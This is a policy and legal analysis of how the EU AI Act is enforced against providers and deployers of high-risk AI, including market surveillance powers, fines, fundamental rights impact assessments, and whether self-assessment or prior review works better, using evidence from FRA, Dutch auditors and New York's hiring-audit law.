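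Authorities also have powers over deployers, although Article 74(12) mentions only providers. Article 74(1) extends Regulation 2019/1020 to everyone the AI Act covers, which lets authorities demand documents and data and make unannounced inspections. An authority that doubts a bank's description of human oversight could ask how often loan officers overruled the model last month and how long they spent on each case.

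Stricter conditions apply to source code access. The authority must make a reasoned request and need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Testing first makes sense for a loan-scoring model, because the code may reveal little about discrimination that the model learned from past decisions. Tests on comparable applicants from both groups would probably reveal more.

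Under Article 78, authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary and must delete them when they no longer need them. If a police force has developed its own system, the technical documentation stays on its premises. The authority can inspect it immediately or obtain a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may have access.

### Evaluation and corrective action

If an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents an unacceptable risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. It must pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. If it identifies risks to fundamental rights, it must inform and cooperate with the national bodies that protect those rights.

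The Act does not define "sufficient reason". A deployer's warning under Article 26(5) will often provide it, since the deployer has already concluded that the system may present an unacceptable risk. A FRIA that rates a risk as high is weaker evidence, because a high risk may still be acceptable. Five FRIAs from different lenders that report the same unexplained pattern would be much harder to dismiss.

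If the system does not comply, the authority must order the relevant operator to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. "Operator" is the Act's term for providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain. A recall can mean disabling a system that deployers already use. The authority sets the period for action, which may not exceed 15 working days or any shorter period in the relevant product law. Regulation 2019/1020 entitles the operator to a hearing first, with at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

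Suppose a financial supervisor orders the correction of a loan-scoring system on 1 March 2028:

1. The operator has until 22 March at the latest to act, assuming no public holidays.
2. If it does not take adequate action, the supervisor must impose provisional measures, such as a recall, and notify the Commission and the other Member States.
3. If the supervisor notifies them on 27 March, they have until 27 June to object. Without an objection, the Act treats the measure as justified.
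4. If another authority objects, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission consults those involved and decides by 27 September.

If the Commission upholds the measure, all Member States must restrict the system. If the Commission rejects the measure, the supervisor must withdraw it. The supervisor can act before the Commission decides, so the system need not stay in use during a dispute between countries.

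All these time limits begin after the authority has found a problem. Article 79 sets no time limit for the evaluation itself, which may take months if the authority has to examine training data. A quick answer matters greatly to a bank that has suspended its system under Article 26(5), and to applicants if the bank is still using it.

The procedure does not apply to AI in products under Section A of Annex I if the product's own law already provides an equivalent procedure. A hospital's tumour software, for example, would then go through the medical device procedure.

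### Wrong classification

Article 80 covers providers that wrongly rely on the exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk. An authority with sufficient reason to think a system is high-risk must evaluate the classification. If the provider was wrong, the authority must order it to comply with the high-risk rules and set a deadline. The 15-day maximum in Article 79 does not apply, presumably because a provider may need much longer to produce documentation and carry out a conformity assessment.

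The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Article 80 itself does not penalise an honest mistake that the provider corrects in time.

Article 80 does not require the authority to inform deployers when it orders a provider to comply. In the example of the city housing office, unless someone tells the city about the order, it will not know that it needs a FRIA and must decide whether it can responsibly keep using a document-sorting tool that nobody has assessed. A careful authority would obtain the provider's customer list and write to every deployer on the day it issues the order.

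Authorities may use the EU database to look for misclassified systems. Because the entries no longer summarise the provider's reasons, an authority will usually have to request the full assessment before it can form an opinion.

### When a compliant system presents an unacceptable risk

Under Article 82, an authority that evaluates a high-risk system may find that it complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must consult the relevant rights body before making this finding. It must then require the relevant operator to remove the risk without undue delay.

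The Article 82 procedure begins with an evaluation under Article 79, so it presumably uses the same standard, which is a risk beyond what is reasonable and acceptable.

Under Article 82, an authority can find a risk unacceptable without finding a breach, even though a compliant provider has judged the residual risk acceptable under Article 9(5). One explanation is that Article 9(5) requires the provider to make a sound judgement with the information it has, and a sound judgement can turn out to be wrong. Another is that the risk may come from something outside the provider's control, such as the people on whom a particular deployer uses the system. Both explanations are inferences, but unless one of them or something similar is right, Article 82 would rarely apply.

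The bank branch where half the applicants belong to group B fits the second explanation. The software company may have met every requirement and kept wrongful refusals below its own limit in its tests, yet the authority may still consider the risk to the branch's applicants unacceptable.

The bank cannot avoid an order by pointing to the company's declaration of conformity or its CE marking, because Article 82 covers systems that comply. The authority could order the bank to change its review procedure or to stop scoring applications at that branch. It could also order the company to change the model, and the company would then have to correct every copy it has supplied in the EU.

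An authority should be able to act against a deployer under Article 82 if the risk comes from the way the deployer uses the system, because the Act's definition of "operator" includes deployers. This is open to objection because the article refers to a system "when placed on the market or put into service", which fits providers better than banks that already use one.

Reliance on the provider may still help the bank avoid a fine. A finding under Article 82 does not by itself mean that anyone broke the Act. The bank would be in a worse position if its own figures had given it reason to suspend the system months earlier and it had not done so, because that breaches Article 26(5). The FRIA can be evidence of when the bank learned of the problem as well as of how carefully it assessed the risk.

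The Member State must immediately inform the Commission and the other Member States of its finding. The Commission then decides whether the national measure is justified, but Article 82 sets no deadline for that decision. Meanwhile, the bank may be unable to use a system it is still paying for, so its purchase contract should cover an order against a compliant product.

### How equality bodies get the documents

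National bodies that enforce fundamental rights law, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen, can obtain documents under Article 77. Originally, they could request them directly but had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the Digital Omnibus, they send the request to that authority, which must grant access without undue delay and, if necessary, obtain the documents from the provider or deployer.

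A body that requests documents must need them for its work and must protect confidential business information. The amended article covers information as well as documents and is no longer limited to systems listed in Annex III. An equality body could therefore also ask about medical software that works less well for women.

If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has infringed fundamental rights law, the body can ask the market surveillance authority for a technical test. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. An equality body without data scientists could use this to have the bank's model tested on matched pairs of applicants.

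These bodies do not automatically receive FRIAs. The authority must inform them of serious incidents that infringe fundamental rights and of rights risks it identifies during an evaluation, but not of every FRIA it receives. A city must enter a summary of its FRIA's findings in the EU database, where an equality body can see that the FRIA exists. A private bank has no such duty, so the equality body may have to wait for a complaint before it knows what to request.

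Recital 36 of the Omnibus preserves any power these bodies have under other laws to question companies directly. That power may be the more useful one where the market surveillance authority is slow or does not yet exist.

### Fines

A deployer that breaches Article 26, for instance by continuing to use a system it should have suspended, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a small lender with a turnover of €20 million faces a fine of at most €600,000.

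Article 99(4), which sets these maximums, does not list Article 27, so the Act itself specifies no fine for a bank that unlawfully fails to carry out or submit a FRIA. The omission may be deliberate, because the legislature added another obligation to the list in 2026 and again left out Article 27.

Article 99(1) requires Member States to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures. National law must therefore specify what happens to a deployer that submits no FRIA, or an incomplete or outdated one, and who imposes the penalty. One country could set a high maximum fine, while another could begin with a warning.

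National law also determines how far authorities can fine public bodies, which make up a large share of the deployers that need a FRIA. A city might face no fine, but an authority could still order it to comply, and a rejected claimant could use any remedies available under national law.

A separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to an authority "in reply to a request". The law requires a bank to submit its FRIA without being asked, so a misleading FRIA may fall outside this rule. If the authority then asks the bank to confirm its error rates, a false answer clearly falls within it. Asking a follow-up question can therefore give the authority a firmer legal basis for a fine.

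Article 75c applies the higher fines to any infringement by operators under the AI Office's supervision, including breaches of provisions that Article 99(4) does not list. For example, a technology company that is not a financial institution might score its customers for credit with a system built on its own general-purpose model. If it fails to carry out a FRIA, it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its turnover, while an ordinary bank that commits the same breach faces whatever penalty its national law provides.

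The AI Office may also accept binding commitments instead of continuing a case, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover to enforce its decisions. It must publish its decisions on commitments and non-compliance. The procedural rules are still in draft. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supports the proposed rules on access to files and limitation periods, but asks for better protection for third parties that give the Commission information.

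When authorities set a fine, they consider how many people were affected, whether the operator was negligent, what it did to limit the harm and whether it reported the infringement itself. A bank that reports a problem early may therefore receive a lower fine.

### Authorities, staff and plans

Member States had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. As of 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act's implementation, nine states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve had made partial progress, such as a draft law or one appointment. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

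Other counts differ, partly because they measure something else. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight single points of contact on the Commission's list in March. A version of that list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also has eight, three of them awaiting final national adoption. It does not yet include Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta.

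Denmark shows that a country can count as "clear" in these figures while its residents do not know where to complain. According to the Future of Life Institute, a Danish law in force since August 2025 gives the coordinating role to the Agency for Digital Government. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report from August, states that the country had not yet designated its national supervisor. The 2025 law may not cover all the rules that have since begun to apply.

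All 27 states have named their fundamental rights bodies, from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. Under the amended Article 77, these bodies must send their requests for documents to a market surveillance authority. In June, Belgium had no such authority to receive requests from its 20 bodies.

The national models vary widely. Cyprus has given every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland has designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. A single authority can more easily notice that several deployers have reported the same fault, but a specialised one is more likely to know what a normal loan refusal looks like.

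The Act requires national authorities to have adequate staff, money and infrastructure, but no EU-wide figures on their staff or budgets appear to have been published by early December. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports the size of the Commission unit that evaluates the most capable AI models. That unit does not supervise banks and cities that use AI, so its size does not indicate how many staff will read their FRIAs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's own enforcement.

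No authority seems to have published a plan for handling FRIAs either. The Commission's draft template and explanatory notice are for deployers. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, covers the Commission's drafts on classification and incident reporting but has no procedure for FRIAs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Member States did share their experience of market surveillance at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 November. They have about a year before the first large group of FRIAs arrives.

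### A possible order of review

The Act does not set an order for reviewing FRIAs. The order below is an inference from the authorities' duties and powers, and from the rule that they should choose their checks according to risk.

1. **Check responsibility and completeness.** The authority confirms that the form belongs with it and covers all six items in Article 27(1). If the form belongs elsewhere, it forwards it. It also acknowledges receipt and makes clear that this is not approval.
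2. **Look for reasons to act at once.** These include a sign of a banned practice, a serious harm without a remedy, or a statement that the deployer could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Such a statement may oblige the authority to begin an evaluation under Article 79.
3. **Compare deployers of the same system.** If several report the same pattern, the cause probably lies with the provider. If only one does, the authority should look first at that deployer's staff, data and applicants.
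4. **Ask for the missing evidence.** The authority requests error rates for each group, records of how often staff overrule the system, and the provider's reasons for accepting the residual risk.
5. **Involve the rights body.** The Act requires this once an evaluation identifies a risk to fundamental rights, but an earlier call may save time.
6. **Decide and record the result.** The authority closes the file, asks for improvements or opens an evaluation, and notes its reasons.

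The authority should also read a random sample of the FRIAs that raised no concern, since deployers choose their own ratings. If one in ten of these had a serious problem that the deployer had not disclosed, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. The authority can also ask providers for their customer lists and compare them with the forms it has received to find deployers that submitted nothing.

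The order matters because it affects how many staff an authority needs. Suppose an authority receives 2,000 FRIAs in a year. Spending six hours on each would take 12,000 hours, or seven to eight full-time staff. Spending half an hour on each and a further six hours on one in ten would take 2,200 hours, which two people could manage. Evaluations under Article 79 would take additional time.

Under this procedure, a bank that wrongly refuses 1 per cent of applicants in both groups would probably receive only the acknowledgement. A bank that wrongly refuses 1 per cent of group A and 4 per cent of group B should expect questions, particularly if its loan officers previously treated both groups alike. If it can show that a better review will soon bring group B's rate down, the authority might reasonably set a date for new figures and take no formal step. If it has no explanation and keeps using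 the system, the authority probably has sufficient reason to evaluate the system and should inform the equality body.

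## Self-assessment or prior review: the arguments and the evidence

A market surveillance authority may read a bank's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) months after the bank has started scoring applicants, or may never read it. The EU chose self-assessment for most high-risk AI systems over the kind of prior approval that drug companies need before they sell a new medicine. The Commission's 2021 proposal let most providers certify their own systems, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino found no significant departure from that default in Parliament's or the Council's amendments.

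Parliament and Council explained in Recital 125 of the Act that they limited outside assessment because professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, and most Annex III systems pose risks of a different kind. The limit is for an initial phase at least, which leaves room for more outside assessment later.

Few critics want an authority to approve every system, though Malgieri and Pasquale, two legal scholars whom Gasiola and colleagues cite, proposed in 2024 that high-risk AI should need a licence. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) accepts self-assessment but wants independent bodies to check it. ENNHRI, the European network of national human rights institutions, wants stricter rules for the assessment and for publishing its results. The European Banking Federation, an industry group, has asked for less duplication between assessments. Its request concerns paperwork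 and does not address who should decide.

### The case for self-assessment

The argument for leaving the decision to the deployer runs as follows:

1. The deployer knows its staff, its procedures and the people affected better than any authority does.
2. Authorities do not have enough staff to review every system before use.
3. Waiting for a review has costs, including for people whom a good system would help.
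4. Deployers will assess carefully because an authority can punish them later.
5. The deployer should therefore decide, and the authority should step in only if something looks wrong.

A bank knows things that a supervisor would take weeks to learn, such as how long its loan officers spend on a file. This is a reason for the bank to write the assessment, but it does not justify giving the bank the final decision, because the bank can put what it knows in the form and a reviewer can ask about the rest. A bank may also know its business well without knowing which rights it may violate, and FRA's interviews suggest that many deployers know little about rights.

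Authorities are short of staff. In the earlier example, reading 2,000 FRIAs at six hours each would occupy seven or eight people. Approving a system would take longer, because the authority would have to test the deployer's claims. At 40 hours per system, it would need about 50 people. But a staff shortage only justifies choosing which systems to review, and legislators could give authorities more staff or make deployers pay for reviews. More staff alone would not be enough, because oversight bodies, as FRA points out, lack practical knowledge of how these systems work, as do deployers.

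Delay can harm people too. In the loan example, the model with human review wrongly refuses 720 fewer people a year in group A than the officers did alone, and 40 more in group B. If an authority took eight weeks to approve the system, about 111 more people in group A would be wrongly refused, and about six fewer in group B. Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as weighing the reduction in risk against the costs to providers, deployers and regulators, so the bank's losses from the delay would count as well. But this argument assumes that the system is an improvement, which is what a review is supposed to find out. A bad system would also keep doing harm for as long as it ran, whereas the delay happens only once.

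Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught as well as on the fine. A bank that thinks only of money will comply if

Chance of detection × fine > saving from non-compliance

Suppose a bank saves €200,000 by ignoring signs that its model has begun to discriminate, and expects a fine of €2 million if the authority finds out. The fine deters the bank only if the chance of detection is above 10 per cent. Banks also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, but these too depend on somebody outside the bank noticing. For a missing fundamental rights impact assessment, any deterrent has to come from national law.

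### The case for prior review

The case for prior review starts from the deployer's interest in the result of its own assessment. When a bank writes its FRIA, it may already have paid for the software, and a low risk rating lets it proceed, so it has a motive for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe.

However, an independent reviewer would depend on much of the same information. New York City requires employers to have hiring software audited by someone with no financial stake in the result. Yet *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of that law, points out that neither the employer nor the auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's training data. An organisation can also decide against a system that it has an interest in using. ENNHRI's *10 key recommendations for Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* cites an assessment in Rotterdam which concluded that the city should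 not use a fraud detection system, because of doubts about its transparency and legality.

Prior review matters most where nobody can undo the harm. FRA gives the example of software that analyses asylum seekers' speech to help determine where they come from. If the software is wrong and officials do not correct it, a person may lose protection, and a later fine does not help someone already deported. Many other harms are less final. A bank, for example, can reconsider a refusal and pay compensation, so this argument supports prior review for some uses but not all.

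People often do not know that a system has treated them badly. The job applicant in the earlier example sees only her own rejection. ENNHRI argues that without the main findings of a FRIA, people may be unable to assess the harm or seek redress. Even if they accept this, opponents of prior review can reply that deployers could publish the information without waiting for approval. But publication helps only if people can find the information and use it. Consumer Reports studied New York's law with Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, and its *New Research* concluded that job seekers could not be expected to do either.

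Checking systems before launch seems safer if authorities rarely detect problems afterwards, but some problems appear only in use. In an earlier example, the rate of wrongful refusals in group B rose from 1 to 9 per cent within a year of launch, and a review before launch would probably have found nothing wrong. An authority that spends all its time on approvals cannot investigate such cases, and a bank may treat approval as a reason to stop looking for problems.

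### How organisations assess rights at present

Much of this disagreement is about how deployers and authorities behave, and there is some evidence on that. The most relevant study is FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA's researchers held 38 interviews on AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The interviews covered Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and twelve with outside experts. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public.

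None of the providers and deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Providers and deployers relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks. They were more aware of discrimination than the people FRA had interviewed for a 2020 report, but this awareness had not necessarily led to better assessments.

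Some people who worked with the same system disagreed on whether it was high-risk. One interviewee thought a system was not high-risk because its safeguards had ruled out any risk, but safeguards do not exempt a system from being classified as high-risk. A 2023 study from Munich, which FRA cites, found the classification unclear for 40 per cent of more than 100 business systems. The study was done before the legislators had agreed on the final text and the exceptions in Article 6(3).

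FRA's interviews are good evidence that organisations did not learn to assess rights simply by using AI in sensitive areas. FRA acknowledges that 26 interviews with providers and deployers are too few to show how common the problem is. It also had difficulty finding people who would talk, and those who refused may have had worse practices or more cautious lawyers.

FRA concludes that self-assessment works properly only when combined with oversight by independent bodies that have enough resources and expertise. The interviews support the claim about self-assessment better than the claim about oversight, which the researchers did not ask about. The interviews also took place before anyone had to do a FRIA. Since then the Commission has published draft guidelines on classification and a draft FRIA template. These may help organisations that did not know what to ask, but they will do less to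 improve assessments by organisations that do not want to find problems.

Trials of assessment forms with real deployers are few and small. FRA reports that in a 2024 pilot of FRAIA, the Dutch government's method for assessing algorithms and fundamental rights, some of the participating government organisations lacked the expertise to carry it out. The Rotterdam assessment, which used the same method (IAMA in Dutch), shows that the method can stop a system. The four Catalan cases described earlier show that organisations can complete an assessment. None of these trials appears to have compared the deployer's ratings with those of an independent team, so they cannot show whether the ratings were right. The Commission began looking for deployers to test its own template only in November 2026.

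### What the Dutch auditors found in 2024

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) covers many more systems than FRA's interviews, but in less depth. The Court asked 70 central government organisations to list their AI systems and interviewed 11 of the organisations in detail, according to a presentation by the Netherlands Court of Audit (2024). The organisations listed 433 systems, including 167 experiments and 141 systems they no longer used.

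The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, sometimes because they had never set a goal. This also weakens the argument from delay, since an organisation that does not know whether its system works cannot say what people lose by waiting for it. Only 5 per cent of the systems were in the government's public Algorithm Register.

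The organisations rated most of their systems as minimal risk. Ewout Irrgang, the Court's vice-president, saw an incentive to do so, because a system with that rating does not have to satisfy all the requirements. Many of the low ratings may still have been correct, since about two thirds of the systems mainly improved internal processes and had no direct impact on citizens or businesses.

These figures describe public bodies before the AI Act required any of them to assess fundamental rights. Many did not weigh risks voluntarily, but a legal duty and a compulsory form may change that. There was little sign of improvement a year later, in August 2025, when the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that organisations were still registering too few systems, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025). The cabinet was responding to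 the data protection authority, and the Court of Audit does not appear to have published a follow-up.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain a bias audit from an independent auditor every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. But the employer decides whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software, but only one might need an audit because they describe their procedures differently.

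For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent). The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, a problem they call "null compliance". An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover it, or might have chosen not to publish a bad result.

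Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.9. In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with low ratios had a reason not to publish them. The city's penalties for a continuing violation are at most about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

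The number of published audits did increase. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months, and by early November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. That is still a small number for a city of New York's size.

The New York State Comptroller then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the enforcement ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 published audits, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department.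 The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

It has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including staff training, better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The city's own AI raises a similar problem. In August, City & State (2026) reported that a state review had criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools.

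New York's experience is a warning for the AI Act. If companies decide whether a law covers them, and nobody keeps a list of those that use the technology, the authority cannot tell which companies are complying and which are evading the law. Complaints are also a poor way to find discrimination that victims cannot see. The AI Act's design is partly similar, since providers decide whether their systems are exempt.

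The EU rules differ from New York's law in important ways, though. The Commission treats a tool that sorts candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, so an employer cannot avoid that classification just by describing its procedure differently. Providers must register exempt systems in a central database. European authorities can make unannounced inspections, whereas New York's law gave the city department no power to investigate on its own initiative. New York's experience also cannot show whether outside audits reduce discrimination, because researchers do not know whether discrimination has risen or fallen since the law took effect.

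### What ENNHRI recommends

ENNHRI's ten recommendations would leave the assessment with the deployer but make it harder to do badly. In two of them, ENNHRI asked the Commission to hold a public consultation on the template and to provide guidance to go with it. The Commission has since started on both, though ENNHRI had also asked for fuller guidelines with practical examples.

ENNHRI wants fundamental rights experts to take part in every FRIA, and is concerned that organisations will leave the work to their data protection officers for efficiency. It says deployers should measure harm against the EU Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights, and give its severity more weight than its likelihood. They should coordinate the FRIA with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) without substituting one for the other. They should also consider harm to society as a whole, such as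 harm to democracy or the environment, and repeat the assessment throughout the system's life.

The other recommendations are to publish the findings, involve the people affected, and focus on preventing violations. ENNHRI suggests "zero questions" for prevention, from a method that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, developed. The deployer asks whether AI is the most appropriate solution, whether it has considered alternatives without automation, and what would happen if it did not use the system. These questions would add the comparison with alternatives that Article 27 lacks.

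Some of ENNHRI's members would gain influence if the Commission followed this advice. Member States have named at least 15 members as bodies that can request documents under Article 77, and ENNHRI recommends drawing on their expertise for complex systems. But ENNHRI does not ask for a power to approve or veto systems. If a bank answered all the questions well and went ahead with a system despite a bad result, publication and complaints would be the main checks on the bank.

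### Designs between self-assessment and approval

An authority could review some systems, or give outsiders a larger role, without approving every system. The table estimates the workload for an authority that receives 2,000 FRIAs a year. The percentages and hours are invented, but they allow a rough comparison.

| Design | Premise it answers | Cost to the authority per year |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of every assessment | Affected people are unaware | About 330 hours, at ten minutes per form to check what the deployer has withheld |
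| Random audits of 5 per cent of deployers | Detection after launch is unlikely | 4,000 hours, at 40 hours per audit |
| Independent review of 10 per cent of assessments | The deployer has a conflict of interest | 200 hours of supervision if deployers pay the reviewers, or 1,200 if the authority does the reviews |
| Consultation of affected groups | Affected people are unaware | 500 hours, at 15 minutes per form to check that it took place |
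| Approval above a set level of remaining risk, for 5 per cent of systems | Some harms are hard to reverse | 4,000 hours, at 40 hours per system |
| Approval of every system | All four premises for prior review, if the authority can judge the systems well | 80,000 hours, at 40 hours per system |

Publishing the assessment takes little extra work because the deployer has already written it. Public bodies must enter a summary of their findings in the EU database, and the legislature could extend this duty to banks and insurers. ENNHRI wants deployers to publish the fullest version possible, with narrow exceptions for matters such as trade secrets and national security. It adds that others could learn from a collection of FRIAs. With a central database, people would not have to search through company websites, as job seekers in New York do. However, a bank that knows its FRIA will be public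 may describe discrimination less frankly, because a rejected applicant could use the text in court.

In a random audit, the authority visits deployers it has no reason to suspect and compares their FRIAs with what they do in practice, which directly raises the chance of detection. If an authority audits 5 per cent of deployers a year and recognises every violation, compliance is cheaper for the bank that saves €200,000 by ignoring discrimination only if the expected fine exceeds €4 million. The quality of the audits matters just as much. If all 17 potential problems in New York were real, the city found only one in 17. At that rate of recognition, the fine would have to exceed €68 million, but the maximum for a bank with a turnover of €2 billion is €60 million. Training auditors better would therefore achieve more than a modest increase in the maximum fine.

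Independent review of a sample of systems would address the conflict of interest. Outside experts would rate each system without seeing the deployer's own rating, and the authority would compare the two. The comparison would also provide evidence, missing from the existing studies, of how often deployers rate their risks too low.

The reviewers would need access and agreed methods. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) criticises New York's rules for leaving it largely to auditors how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In the Netherlands, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted data access, disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor, and uncertainty about which measure of fairness to use as problems for auditing. The authority should also choose the reviewers itself, even if deployers pay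 for them, because a reviewer chosen by a deployer has a reason to please it.

Consulting affected groups can reveal problems that neither the bank nor the authority would think of, such as that recent immigrants often cannot produce the payslips the bank's form requires. The deployer bears most of the cost. The groups need facts such as error rates to contribute more than general opinions. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that affected communities, worker representatives and regulators need enough information to test whether safeguards operate in practice. Consultation does not remove the conflict of interest, since a bank can listen to objections and launch the system anyway.

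Requiring approval only above a set level of remaining risk would focus the authority's time on the most serious cases. The GDPR's duty to consult the data protection authority is similar, and deployers could avoid approval the same way they can avoid that consultation, by giving their own systems a low rating. A legislature could instead tie approval to facts that are harder to adjust, such as whether a wrong output can lead to detention, deportation or the loss of a basic income. The severity-first approach of Gasiola and colleagues could also save regulators work, because regulators would estimate probability only for systems that could do severe harm.

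Such a rule would cover police face recognition and the analysis of asylum seekers' speech, but probably not the bank's loan-scoring system. Group B would then depend on random audits. On the figures above, random audits and approval of the most serious uses would together take 8,000 hours a year, or about five full-time staff, compared with 50 if the authority had to approve every system.
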